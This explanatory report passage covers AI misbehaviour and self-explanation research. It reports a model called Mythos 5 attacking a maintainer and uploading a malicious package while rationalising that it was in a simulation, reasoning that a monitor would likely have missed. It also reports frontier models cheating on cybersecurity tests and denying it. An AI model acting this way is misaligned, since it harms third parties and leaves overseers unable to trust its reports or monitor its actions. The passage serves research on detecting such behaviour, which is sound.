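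Anthropic used its constitution-based methods on every production model from Opus 4.5 up to the May 2026 report, and Mythos 5 came out the following month. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 in the same way, good results on blackmail tests did not carry over to a long, difficult cybersecurity task. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests could miss situations in which Claude would do harm.

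### Checking explanations against behavior

Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument for this claim that they considered clearly invalid. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects also contain one. Another was that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. Here Mythos 5 used a correct safety rule as evidence that the attack must be allowed.

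All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suggest that training may have favored reasoning that lets the model finish its task, but call their evidence indirect. In September 2026, Anthropic reported similar behavior in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed an incident of this kind, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

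A model may also deny what it did. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

People's explanations of their own behavior can be wrong too, but a model's are easier to check because researchers can run it again with one thing changed. Nobody can send a driver down the same street at the same moment without the van. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this advantage to train models to explain themselves. They gave a model a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: A", removed the hint, and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained the model to predict the effect, using the objective:

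L = −(average of log π(e | q)) + λ × (change in behavior since the start of training)

Here *q* is the question of how the answer would change without the hint, and *e* is the correct reply for the model as it was before training. The second term discourages the model from changing how it answers ordinary questions.

Some behavior changed anyway, which made the training labels out of date. Suppose a model at first chose A with the hint and B without it, but chose B both times after training. Its label still describes the answer as depending on the hint, which is no longer true. In such cases, the model's explanation matched its current behavior 79 percent of the time, although that behavior had never appeared in its training. The figure was 82 percent when the model judged people's conduct in personal disputes, and 63 percent when it explained whether a user's stated role affected its refusal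 of a request. Without the second term, the explanations matched the old behavior better than the new.

Changes to the model's internal activity that altered its answer also tended to alter its explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the second term). This suggests that the model used some of the same processes to answer and to explain, rather than just repeating plausible reasons.

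Mythos 5's justification fails the same test. If it had attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, clarifications that changed its answer about the maintainer should have made it attack less, but they did not. However, the test works only for cues that someone has thought to change. Guo and colleagues chose the hints and roles and asked the model about each one. A model trained this way could accurately report whether a parked van affected its speed, but it might never mention the gap under the van unless somebody asked.
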